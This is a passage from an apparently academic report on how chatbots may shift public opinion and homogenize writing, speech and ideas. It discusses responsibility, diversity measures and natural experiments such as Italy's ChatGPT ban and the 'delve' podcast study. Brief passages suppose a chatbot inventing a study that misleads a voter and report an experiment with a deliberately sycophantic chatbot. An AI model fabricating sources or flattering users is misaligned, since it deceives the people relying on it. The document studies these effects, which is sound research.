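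A voter's reasons for changing her mind matter more for deciding whether the chatbot's developer did anything wrong. Suppose one voter reads an accurate summary from the chatbot, looks up two of the studies and concludes that a basic income would reduce poverty. Another reaches the same conclusion because the chatbot invented a study. The developer helped to change both opinions, but only the second voter has grounds for complaint. An opinion poll counts them the same way. An attributable fraction for lung cancer measures harm, but one for support for a basic income would combine people who learned something with people who were deceived.

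Agency is also a weaker defence when people don't notice an influence and so can't easily weigh it, as with the slanted writing assistants. Chatbot users who ask for the best case for a basic income, by contrast, choose the slant themselves. A fair division of responsibility would have to treat these cases differently even if support rose by the same amount in each.

### Duties that come before any harm

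Another response is to assign responsibility in advance, without waiting for proof of who caused what. Thompson's 2014 article proposes "prospective design responsibility", in which an organisation appoints particular people to watch for faults in its structure and to correct them or recommend changes. If they neglect the task, it is clear whom to blame, even when many other people contributed to the failure. Thompson admits that it is ironic to solve the problem of many hands by adding more people, though their jobs are better defined.

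The official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to assign individual blame and instead found general faults such as a "failure of imagination". In Thompson's view, its report therefore gave reformers little idea of which jobs to redesign.

A chatbot developer could make one named person responsible for testing answers on contested policies before each release, and another for recording what changed. Businesses that add system prompts could have similar duties for those prompts. A regulator could check whether developers and businesses had done this work without knowing whether any voters had changed their minds.

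The comparison with physical safety is imperfect here too. Everyone agrees that an oil well should not explode, but there is no agreed level of public support for a basic income that a chatbot should preserve. People can dispute even what counts as "balanced" when the evidence favours one side. Developers' duties about beliefs therefore have to be duties about conduct, such as testing for slant, correcting false claims and publishing the rules a model follows. A developer that skipped the tests would be at fault even if national support for a basic income had stayed at 40 percent.

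## Are people who use language models becoming more alike?

Attributing a cultural change to a chatbot's values only makes sense if there has been a change. In the invented case, the change is a rise in average support for a basic income. Homogenization is a fall in the differences between people's ideas, texts or values, and it can happen while averages stay the same. If strong supporters and strong opponents of a basic income all move toward the middle, people become more alike, but support may stay at 40 percent.

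Articles on the subject often treat three claims as one: that chatbots give similar answers, that people who write with chatbots produce similar texts, and that these people are coming to think alike. There is strong evidence for similar answers and fairly good evidence for similar texts, though the effect on texts is usually small. There is little evidence that people are coming to think alike.

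### How researchers measure sameness

Most studies use embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two lists A and B, the cosine similarity is

A · B / (|A| |B|).

It equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and is near 0 when they are unrelated. Researchers usually average it over every pair of texts in a group, so a hundred essays give 4,950 comparisons.

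Other studies measure vocabulary, such as how many different words a text uses, or count distinct ideas. A plain count gives an idea that appears once the same weight as one that appears in every text. Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use for species, corrects for this. With p for each idea's share of all mentions, it is

exp(−Σ p ln p).

Four equally common ideas score 4. If one idea accounts for 85 percent of the mentions and the other three for 5 percent each, the score is 1.8. The most direct measure for values is the spread of people's answers to survey questions.

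These measures can give conflicting results even in a simple example. Suppose a nurse, a farmer and a student each write a paragraph in favour of a basic income. The nurse mentions unpaid carers and night shifts, the farmer bad harvests and land prices, and the student rent and exams. Each then rewrites the paragraph with a chatbot, keeping one original reason and adding the same three suggestions: poverty, automation and simpler administration.

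| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons in each paragraph | 2 | 4 |
| Overlap between any two paragraphs | 0% | 60% |
| Distinct reasons in the group | 6 | 6 |
| Hill-Shannon diversity of the group | 6 | 5.3 |

Each paragraph has become richer, and a reader who saw only one would probably think it had improved. But any two paragraphs now share three of their five distinct reasons. Counting the reasons in the group does not show this increase in overlap.

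In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues report a similar pattern in personal statements by 372,793 college applicants. After ChatGPT's release in 2022, the words became more varied, but whole essays became more alike in meaning. Raters nevertheless judged the later essays more creative.

### Similar answers

The *Artificial Hivemind* study compared models only with one another. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same short creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people, as Dolan reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (2026). Individual chatbots did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but the chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's.

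Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, studied factual claims instead of creative ideas. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 differently worded requests. They then split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, grouped the claims that meant the same thing, and calculated the Hill-Shannon diversity for each topic. GPT-5, the most varied model, scored 2,621 on average. The top 40 pages of a Google search scored 3,110, or 18.7 percent higher. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), describes GPT-5's answers as at least 18.7 percent less varied than Google's, but on these figures the difference is about 16 percent.

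Newer models made more varied claims than older ones in every family tested except Alibaba's Qwen. Models also gave more varied answers when they could draw on web pages than when they relied only on their training. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, possibly because they memorise more of their training text.

The comparison is between a model's entire output across 200 requests and all the text on 40 web pages, but nobody reads either in full. Someone who asks a chatbot one question may see more distinct claims than someone who opens a single search result. The measure also counts claims whether or not they are true, so invented facts could raise a model's score. And it doesn't measure what people learn, which Luettgau and colleagues found to be about the same with a chatbot as with a search engine.

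### Similar texts

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports a well-known early experiment on whether similar suggestions lead to similar writing. People wrote short stories, either alone or with up to five three-sentence story ideas from a language model. The stories were eight sentences long, according to *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). Evaluators rated stories as more creative and better written when the writers had AI ideas, especially if those writers were less creative. But the stories with AI ideas were also more similar to one another.

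Later studies mostly agree. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 61 results from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working alone, and found a small homogenizing effect. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same analysis, puts the effect at 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a score from the AI group would exceed one from the other group about 59 percent of the time, versus 50 percent if AI made no difference. The effect was larger when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, than when they listed creative uses for a paperclip.

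In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied what people argue as well as how they write. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. About half of those 55 used it to generate much of their text. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among these heavy users than in the group without access. Their essays also clustered tightly in embedding space, away from the essays people wrote alone.

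The researchers randomised access to the chatbot, but participants decided how heavily to use it. People with no firm opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let a chatbot write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would remove this problem. If access made no difference to the lighter users, the increase in neutral essays across the whole group would be about 34 percent, half the headline figure.

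A second part of the study avoids this problem by giving the same drafts to people and models. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 students had written essays about self-driving cars and revised them after expert feedback. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the feedback to three models. The students' revisions had changed the meaning slightly and in many directions, while the models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, even when told to make minimal edits. One student had concluded that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, removed "perhaps" and added that this would be true until the country could introduce them efficiently. A student might have rejected that edit, though, so this part of the study doesn't show what people would submit after using a model.

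*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) measures how much of the similarity among AI drafts remains after writers turn them into final texts. It divides the extra similarity of the final texts by the extra similarity of the AI drafts, both relative to unassisted writing. For example, if average similarity is 0.30 for unassisted texts, 0.50 for AI drafts and 0.40 for final texts, writers have kept half of the homogenization. The study calculates this separately for writers rewarded for originality and writers rewarded for technical quality, since people may edit more heavily when they have a reason to be different.

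Texts can also become more alike by moving toward one group's style. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, in which Indian and American writers received AI suggestions that made their writing more Western. An average similarity score would rise by the same amount if each group had moved halfway toward the other. Researchers have to measure how far each group moved to tell these cases apart.

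### Words or ideas?

Similar wording doesn't always mean similar ideas. Wording and ideas are easier to separate in code, because programmers can solve a problem the same way while naming everything differently. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) analysed 61,565 programs that people submitted to data science competitions on the website Kaggle.

The clearest change was in a trivial choice, the seed, which is an arbitrary starting number that many of these programs need so that others can reproduce their results. Programmers have long liked 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT appeared, about 42 percent of the programs that set a seed used that number. By May 2026 the share was 92 percent, compared with the roughly 56 percent it would have reached at the earlier rate of growth.

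Burtch found that programs in the same contest became more alike in wording, but found no significant change in how alike their approaches were. Variable names and routine code for loading and plotting data converged most, while the choice of machine learning algorithm did not converge. Burtch's explanation is that people become more alike in the decisions they leave to the model. For example, a contestant may tell the assistant which algorithm to use but not what to call the variables.

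The evidence that approaches stayed diverse is weaker than this summary suggests. Relative to the earlier trend, the average distance between programs fell by 0.0017 a month in wording and by an estimated 0.0007 in approach. The 95 percent interval for approach runs from a fall of 0.0021 to a rise of 0.0006, so approaches could have converged as fast as wording. The difference between the two is much clearer on a second measure, which estimates how many independent dimensions the programs vary along. But approaches were also somewhat more similar in contests with more AI-written code, and the reduction in distance was about half that for wording.

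Findings on ordinary prose conflict more sharply. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises an analysis of more than 880,000 texts, which found that language models make writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning. Moon and colleagues found that application essays did become more similar in meaning. Burtch's explanation could reconcile these results if applicants let the chatbot choose their themes, while other writers use it mainly to polish what they already want to say. The studies also use different texts and measures, which may explain part of the disagreement.

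Changes in what people write about can also make their writing look more alike. Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 between two texts on the same topic and 0.2 between two on different topics. With ten equally popular topics, the overall average is 0.24. If an election then leads half of the writers to choose one topic, and the rest divide evenly among the other nine, the average rises to 0.31, although nobody treats any topic differently. Burtch reduces this problem by comparing programs within the same contest. The problem is harder to avoid with application essays. For example, the US Supreme Court's decision to end race-conscious admissions in June 2023 may have changed what applicants chose to write about. Moon and colleagues also ran three controlled experiments, in which AI use produced the same combination of varied words and similar ideas.

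Language was already becoming more uniform before chatbots. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, note that earlier communication technologies contributed to a gradual loss of linguistic variety. Researchers who start their comparison in 2022 can mistake the continuation of an old trend for an effect of ChatGPT. The share of the seed 42, for example, was already rising by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT.

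### Similar minds

People who hand in an essay written by a chatbot may not believe what it says. In the experiment on money and happiness, heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, though they were as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone were with theirs. The researchers classified the position each essay took, which may not have been the writer's own. De Rooij and Biskjaer go further than their evidence when they tell Dolan that AI "can indeed lead people to think alike", because most of the studies they pooled measured what people produced while using AI.

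A score can also stay the same when texts stop reflecting their authors. If a chatbot gave each user an argument written by a random other person, the group's texts would be as varied as before, but few would express the views of the person who submitted them.

AI-generated text can have consequences even when it doesn't change anyone's mind. For about 9,000 papers submitted to an AI conference, Abdulhai and colleagues compared a review that a detection program classified as human-written with one it classified as AI-generated. The average score was 4.43 in the AI reviews and 4.13 in the human ones, and the AI reviews were more than twice as likely to comment on reproducibility. If reviewers submit such text unchanged, it can affect which papers the conference accepts.

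One way to study people's own ideas is to take the chatbot away. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, randomly assigned 61 students in China to do creative tasks with or without ChatGPT for five days. Everyone worked without it on the day before, the day after, and again about a month later. One daily task was to list unusual uses for an object, such as a brick. These are the average similarities between answers:

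| Day | Worked alone throughout | Used ChatGPT on days 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, nobody used ChatGPT | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 2 to 6, average | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 7, nobody used ChatGPT | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 30, nobody used ChatGPT | 0.33 | 0.39 |

On day 30, the gap was still nearly half as large as it had been during the five days with ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues conclude that the homogenization persisted even though the boost to creativity had disappeared.

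The result is far from secure. The gap was twice as large on day 30 as on day 7, though the effect should have been fading. This may be partly because each day used a different object. Also, the 31 students in the ChatGPT group form 465 pairs, but each student appears in 30 of them, so a standard significance test that treats the pairs as independent will exaggerate how certain the result is. De Rooij and Biskjaer also find signs of persistence, but from only a few studies, and they call this evidence preliminary.

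*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides better evidence on people's own judgements. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to another person and whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to no chatbot, an ordinary chatbot, or one instructed to be more sycophantic (more inclined to flatter and agree).

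In one experiment, talking to an ordinary chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations (SD) closer together, even though the chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for the user's side than against it. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the conversations would push these people further apart. Some of the convergence was probably learning, since the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 SD in tasks with a correct answer, and people who move toward the same answer become more alike. But convergence was about as large in tasks that depended on personal preference. The experiment measured decisions straight after the conversation, so it can't show whether any change in people's preferences lasted.

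There is even less direct evidence on how language models affect how much people's values differ. Most persuasion experiments report a change in average opinion, but a chatbot that shifted everyone's opinion by the same amount in the same direction would change the average without making people more alike. If everyone instead moved 5 percent of the way toward a common point, they would become more alike, and the standard deviation of their answers would fall by 5 percent, for example from 20 to 19 on a 100-point scale. A researcher would need about 3,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that fall, assuming that answers follow a bell curve.

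Some researchers look for convergence outside experiments, in Change.org petitions or the spread of the word "delve" in speech. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) tests for a loss of diversity in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Such records cover far more people than experiments do, but they show what people write or say, not what they believe.

### A company's rule or average text

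Even where homogenization is well established, it may have nothing to do with a developer's values. Many critics blame the basic design of language models. Sandra Matz, a social scientist at Columbia, told CBS News that models predict the most likely next word and that "by definition, that's average" (*AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*). *When artificial intelligence makes everything similar* also argues that generative models are inherently prone to regression toward the mean.

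But prediction alone doesn't have to reduce variety. Suppose 60 percent of writers defend a basic income mainly by discussing poverty and 40 percent by discussing automation. A model that learned these shares perfectly, and chose its answers in proportion, would be as varied as the writers. Developers usually make a model less random than this by lowering a setting called temperature. With the temperature at half its neutral value, the share of answers about poverty becomes

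0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 69 percent.

If the model always chose the most likely answer, the share would be 100 percent. Training on human ratings can have the same result. If raters prefer the poverty argument six times out of ten, a model earns the highest average rating by using it every time. Sourati and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of training reduces variety in style. Raising the temperature doesn't easily fix this, since Wenger and Kenett found that more randomness led to nonsensical sentences.

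The spread of the number 42 is a clear case of homogenization without a value choice. The number was already common in human code, and developers probably had no policy on it. A Western slant is less clear-cut. Wright and colleagues compared models' claims about topics from eight countries with the English and local-language Wikipedias. The claims matched the English one more closely for five of the countries, and the local-language one more closely for none. This is probably because so much of the training text is in English. Developers may not have wanted the slant, but they do choose which text to collect and whether to correct for what is missing.

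The neutral essays about money and happiness could come from a value choice, such as a rule to give each side equal space. They could also come from raters who prefer cautious answers. Changing only the rule would show whether it is the cause. Instructions can have an effect this large, since *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) found that changing the prompt, with the same model, made student essays more varied instead of more alike.

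Conlon and Schwardmann come closest to testing a value choice, because developers decide how readily a chatbot should agree with its users. Instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic weakened the convergence between people with opposite leanings, but didn't push them further apart than having no chatbot. A developer that made its chatbot less flattering, as many critics want, might therefore make its users' decisions more alike.

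## What uneven access across countries and dates can show

Ideally, researchers would test a chatbot's effect on culture by giving it to randomly chosen countries and withholding it from others for several years. They can't do that, but companies often launch a product in one country before another, and governments occasionally block products. If the timing of a launch or block is unrelated to the outcome being studied, it can stand in for random assignment. Researchers call this a natural experiment, and one example is the spread of Fox News from town to town. Comparing whole countries also captures spillover to people who don't use the chatbot.

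### Comparing changes instead of levels

In a variant of the invented case, the chatbot launches in country A a year before it launches in country B. Pollsters measure support for a basic income in both countries just before the first launch and again just before the second:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, which has the chatbot | 40% | 43% | +3 |
| Country B, which is still waiting | 38% | 39% | +1 |
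| Difference between A and B | 2 | 4 | +2 |

After the launch, support is four points higher in A than in B, but A was already two points ahead. Support in A has risen by three points, but it also rose by one point in B, where nobody had the chatbot. A difference-in-differences analysis corrects for both:

(43 − 40) − (39 − 38) = 2 points.

The calculation relies on the parallel trends assumption, which here means that support in A would have risen by one point without the chatbot, as it did in B. If a wave of layoffs in A would have raised support by 2.5 points anyway, the chatbot's true effect was only half a point. Nobody can observe A without the chatbot, so researchers check whether support moved together in the two countries before the launch. A good match makes the assumption more believable, but it can't rule out an effect from layoffs that started in the same month as the chatbot.

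The estimate also combines the sampling error of four polls. The margin of error on the two-point effect is about six points with 1,000 people in each poll, and about two points with 10,000.

Sometimes no single country makes a good comparison. Researchers can then use a synthetic control, a weighted mix of several countries that matches the exposed one before the launch:

| | Three polls before the launch | Poll after the launch |
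|---|---|---|
| Country A | 36, 38, 40 | 43 |
| Country C | 34, 35, 36 | 37 |
| Country D | 38, 41, 44 | 46 |
| Half C and half D | 36, 38, 40 | 41.5 |

Before the launch, support was rising more slowly in C than in A, and faster in D, but the average of C and D matched A exactly. After the launch, that average serves as an estimate of what support in A would have been without the chatbot, which gives an estimated effect of 1.5 points. In real studies, a computer chooses how much weight each country gets in the average. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. A match over three polls could easily be due to luck, so researchers look for a match that holds over a long period.

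### A petition tool that reached Australia late

Change.org, a website where people start and sign petitions, added an AI writing tool in 2023. The user types a short description of a cause, and a model from OpenAI drafts the petition. Change.org tested the tool on some users from April to September, then launched it fully in the United States, Britain and Canada at the start of October. Users in Australia did not get it until late December.

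In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) used the eleven weeks in between as a natural experiment. They collected 1.5 million petitions and based their main estimates on about 279,000 of them, from the 65 weeks before testing began and the eleven weeks after the full launch. They left out the test months because they couldn't tell which users had the tool. Before testing, petition trends in Australia were similar to those in the other three countries.

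| Measure | Before the tool | Estimated effect of access | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +53.6 words (49%) | 47.1 to 60.2 |
| Reading level, in US school grades | 8 | +1.5 grades (19%) | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| Average similarity between petitions | 0.240 | +0.056 (23%) | 0.049 to 0.063 |

The vocabulary changed too. Titles had mostly used short verbs such as "stop" and "let", but "implement" and "establish" became much more common after the launch.

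Access to the tool did not help petitions win support. The share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, which is not statistically significant, and the share that reached ten signatures did not improve either. Yet independent raters rated the petitions written with access as better written and more persuasive, by close to a standard deviation on each measure. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the drafts may lack local detail, that readers may suspect AI use, or that people may do less to promote a petition they barely wrote. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

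Researchers studying AI writing outside the laboratory usually have to guess who used a chatbot, which one, and what they asked it to do. Here everyone used the same model and interface, with a hidden prompt that did not change during the eleven weeks, and Change.org staff confirmed the launch dates. People could also write petitions with ChatGPT separately, but Australians could do so as easily as Americans, so the comparison should remove that influence.

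The estimates measure the effect of having access to the tool, so they include people who had access but didn't use it. A detector the researchers built for this tool classified slightly more than half of the petitions written with access as AI-generated. If exactly half were AI-generated, a quarter of all pairs would consist of two AI-generated petitions. If the whole rise in similarity came from those pairs, their average similarity would have risen by about 0.22, to 0.46.

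A change in who used the site doesn't seem to explain the results. Among people who wrote two petitions, those who gained access to the tool in between made their second one 39 percent longer, compared with 6 or 7 percent for people whose access hadn't changed. The same data are weaker evidence that the tool did harm, because the odds of receiving a comment fell by 25 percent between the two petitions for people who gained access, but by 34 percent for people who had the tool both times.

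The comparison's main weakness is that it depends on a single control country. On 14 October 2023, two weeks into the comparison, Australians voted in a referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament. If many of them wrote petitions about it, Australian petitions would have become more alike for a reason unrelated to AI, and the study would understate the tool's effect. The results were similar in a synthetic control that added New Zealand and India, where the tool also arrived late.

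### Italy's month without ChatGPT

In 2023, Italy's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI collected and processed personal data. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy from 31 March to 28 April, according to *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024). The authority's order was unrelated to how Italians worked or what they believed, so it created a natural experiment. Several researchers used it to study programmers, because GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, records their daily activity.

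Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared about 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing finished software on a given day fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Broader measures of their output did not change significantly.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced that analysis with one of more than 36,000 programmers, covering four working days before the ban and four after. They found no overall effect on output. Less experienced programmers became about 8 percent more likely to produce something on a given day, although this result is only marginally significant. Project owners also accepted more of their suggested changes. One possible reason is that ChatGPT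 had been giving beginners code with errors they couldn't recognise.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks, including the four weeks of the ban. Output in Italy fell by 6.4 percent during the ban, and by 15.2 percent among the quarter of programmers who had joined GitHub most recently. They argue that four days is too short to see such effects, but this can't be the whole explanation, because their own estimates show a 7.9 percent drop in the first week of the ban, which includes the four days when the earlier study found no overall change. The two studies also use different control countries, measures of output and definitions of a beginner, and it isn't clear which of these matters most.

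Italians could get around the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared search and network data for Italy with data for a synthetic Italy built from other European Union countries. On the first working day of the ban, searches about VPNs were 52 percentage points higher in Italy than in the synthetic version. Use of bridges, hard-to-block entry points to the anonymity network Tor, rose by about 9 percent over the week.

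Some Italians may also have switched to other tools. GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for writing code, still worked. The 2024 paper by Kreitmeir and Raschky also lists Claude and Google's Bard as available alternatives, but Bonabi and colleagues report that neither had launched in Europe yet. They also found similar effects in programming languages Copilot supported and those it didn't, which suggests that few people used Copilot as a replacement.

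None of these studies measured opinions, and a month's interruption would have revealed very little about them. In the earlier toy calculation, where people keep 95 percent of the accumulated shift each week, an Italian user would be 0.037 SD behind a similar French user after four weeks without ChatGPT. If one Italian in ten had been a user, the ban would have changed the gap between the two countries' average opinions by 0.0037 SD. A researcher would need more than two million people in each of four polls to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that change.

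The ban also came only four months after ChatGPT's release, so any effect had little time to build up. If an effect had already become permanent, removing the chatbot would not have revealed it. And any change in how Italians felt about AI or privacy could have come from news about the ban.

### Access and exposure

A country without official access can still have many users. Suppose a chatbot raises support for a policy by five points among the people who use it. After the launch, 40 percent of adults in country A use it, and so do 15 percent in country B, where it is officially unavailable. The true effect on national support in A is two points, but difference-in-differences gives

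5 × (0.40 − 0.15) = 1.25 points.

Dividing 1.25 points by 0.25, the gap in use, recovers the five-point effect on users if users in both countries respond alike. But the calculation requires reliable figures on use, and people who evade a restriction have a reason to hide their use.

Countries where a model is restricted can be very poor controls, because people there may use it anyway. OpenAI restricts ChatGPT in several countries, including China and Russia. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) searched scientific preprints, which are papers posted online before formal publication, for words typical of early ChatGPT. They estimate that 12.6 percent of preprints involved ChatGPT by August 2023, and that use was 7.7 percent higher in restricted countries than elsewhere. A study of scientific writing that treated China as a country without ChatGPT would therefore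 have used an exposed group as its control.

*Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares groups chosen by likely chatbot use instead of official access. One group was 2.47 million abstracts by Chinese researchers at Chinese institutions, and the other was 331,000 abstracts by researchers with English names at American and British institutions. In 2024 the Chinese abstracts moved toward longer words and shorter sentences relative to the others. American and British researchers use chatbots too, so Lin and colleagues treat their estimates as lower bounds. That is reasonable only if chatbots change both groups' writing in the same direction, which is what the researchers found when they had models polish older abstracts.

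Even where access is equal, people may use a chatbot for different things. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) examines 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot. People in poorer countries used it more for schoolwork, and people in richer countries more for leisure. The share of conversations about politics also varies widely between world regions, according to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*. In sub-Saharan Africa, users sought information in nearly 70 percent of their messages in political conversations. The same chatbot could therefore affect opinion differently in two countries even if people in both responded to its answers in the same way.

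### "Delve" in podcasts

ChatGPT became available throughout the English-speaking world on 30 November 2022, so no English-speaking country can serve as a control. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues compared words instead of countries in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024). The team later extended its data to April 2026.

Early versions of ChatGPT had a distinctive vocabulary. When GPT-3.5 polished scientific abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained "delve" rose about 380-fold. If people were picking up ChatGPT's vocabulary, they should have started saying "delve" more often, while their use of words that ChatGPT uses at a normal rate should have followed its earlier trend.

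Someone who reads from a script may be reading a chatbot's words, so the researchers trained a program to recognise spontaneous speech. They kept 824,634 podcast episodes, with about 737,000 hours of conversation. For "delve", they built a synthetic control from words whose use had followed a similar trend over the previous six years. They excluded words that ChatGPT uses unusually often or rarely, as well as the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", because people who start saying "delve" may stop saying its synonyms.

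| Podcasts | Use of "delve" 13 to 18 months after release | Use in the last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 44% above its synthetic control | 15% below |
| Education | 32% above | 11% below |
| Business | 31% above | 30% below |
| Sample from all categories | 9% above | 35% below |

The early rise in science and technology podcasts has a 95 percent interval of 22 to 63 percent. The evidence is weaker elsewhere. In sports podcasts, "delve" was 7 percent below its control over the same period.

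A gap between a word and its synthetic control could also arise by chance. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis on each of the 100 comparison words as if it were the one ChatGPT favoured. None diverged from its control as sharply as "delve" did, relative to how closely each word had matched its control before ChatGPT. "Delve" therefore ranks first among 101 words, which gives a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01.

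In another placebo test, the researchers took the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most and pretended that it had come out in each of 28 earlier months, all early enough that the 18 months after the false release ended before the real one. On average, use of the words sped up after the real release but not after the false ones. This makes it less likely that ChatGPT had merely adopted words that were already becoming fashionable. After the real release, use of 28 of the words sped up, clearly so for 13, and use of the other eight slowed down, clearly so for two.

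These tests can't fully establish that the comparison words were unaffected. If ChatGPT changed how people speak in general, it may have affected those words too. The study would then measure how much more ChatGPT affected the words it uses unusually often than the comparison words, and that difference would still be an influence on speech.

### From a conversation to a habit

Podcast data can't show whether speakers learned "delve" from ChatGPT, from articles written with it, or from one another. To test whether people pick up words directly from a chatbot, Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with one. The chatbot always used one of two synonyms, such as "cup" or "mug", chosen at random for each person. Participants then solved unrelated puzzles for three minutes and described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present.

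Participants used the chatbot's word in 58 percent of cases and the alternative in 23 percent. When they had to choose between the two, they picked the chatbot's word 63 percent of the time. Only 15 people noticed anything about its vocabulary. The experiment shows that people can pick up a chatbot's words without realising it, though it followed them for only a few minutes. It also used words like "mug" that carry almost no opinion, so participants had no reason to resist them, unlike people whose chatbot argues against a policy they support.

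### Why "delve" fell again

Use of "delve" began to fall around mid-2024. OpenAI had just made a newer model, GPT-4o, available for free, and people had begun to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing. A researcher who stopped collecting data at that point could have concluded that ChatGPT had permanently changed the language.

Less exposure could explain part of the fall. When polishing abstracts, GPT-4o raised the odds of "delve" about 40-fold, far less than GPT-3.5, and GPT-5 slightly reduced them. But less exposure alone should have returned the word's use to about the level of the synthetic control. It fell below that level, which suggests that some speakers were avoiding the word, perhaps so as not to sound like a chatbot. The later estimates are less secure because they assume that, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, the comparison words still show how often people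 would have used "delve" without it.

The reversal is evidence that a cultural change caused by a chatbot can be temporary, but not that all such changes are, since use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed high. Speakers can easily avoid "delve" once they know where it came from. They may be less likely to drop an opinion or a way of framing an argument, because it is harder to recognise as a chatbot's influence.

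This trace was detectable because one model, GPT-3.5, dominated the market for about 18 months and had an unusual vocabulary. People now use many models, and newer ones have fewer verbal quirks. An equally large influence on speech would be harder to detect today, and much harder to attribute to one company.

### Opinions and values

No convincing study has yet used uneven access to measure a chatbot's effect on opinions or values. The closest work compares periods before and after ChatGPT's release.

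In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed millions of comments from Reddit's largest political forum. After ChatGPT's release, liberal users posted more liberal comments and conservative users posted more conservative ones. The average shift would move a typical user on either side into the most extreme 30 percent of that side. Comments also became less hostile. The shift toward the extremes came mainly from less active users, whose comments showed more signs of AI help. Comments that seemed AI-assisted tended to echo the post they replied to.

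Everyone on the forum gained access to ChatGPT at once, so there was no group without it to compare against. ChatGPT was also released three weeks after the 2022 US midterm elections. Wang and colleagues ran several tests to rule out the elections and wider trends on Reddit, but such tests can't exclude every other change in the same months. The study also measured slant by comparing the wording of comments with speeches in Congress. A chatbot that made comments longer and more formal might raise the comments' slant scores without making anyone's position more extreme.

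Comments also don't show what people believe. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a reply to a liberal post may publish a more liberal comment than they would have written alone, without changing their views. In Conlon and Schwardmann's randomised experiment, an ordinary chatbot instead brought people's decisions closer together.

Surveys measure opinions more directly, but have a similar timing problem. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports that people in Switzerland became less accepting of AI between 2022 and 2023, and more likely to want human control over decisions such as medical diagnoses. There was no comparable population without chatbots. The study names news coverage of AI, including reports of models' errors and biases, as a likely cause. Opinion can therefore change after a chatbot arrives for reasons that have little to do with its answers.

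### A whole tool or one rule

Suppose a flawless study found that a year of access to a chatbot had raised a country's support for a basic income by two percentage points. The study would compare having the chatbot with not having it, so it couldn't show whether the rise came from a rule telling the chatbot to say which way the evidence leans, from a slant in the training text, or from accurate facts that people would otherwise never have looked up.

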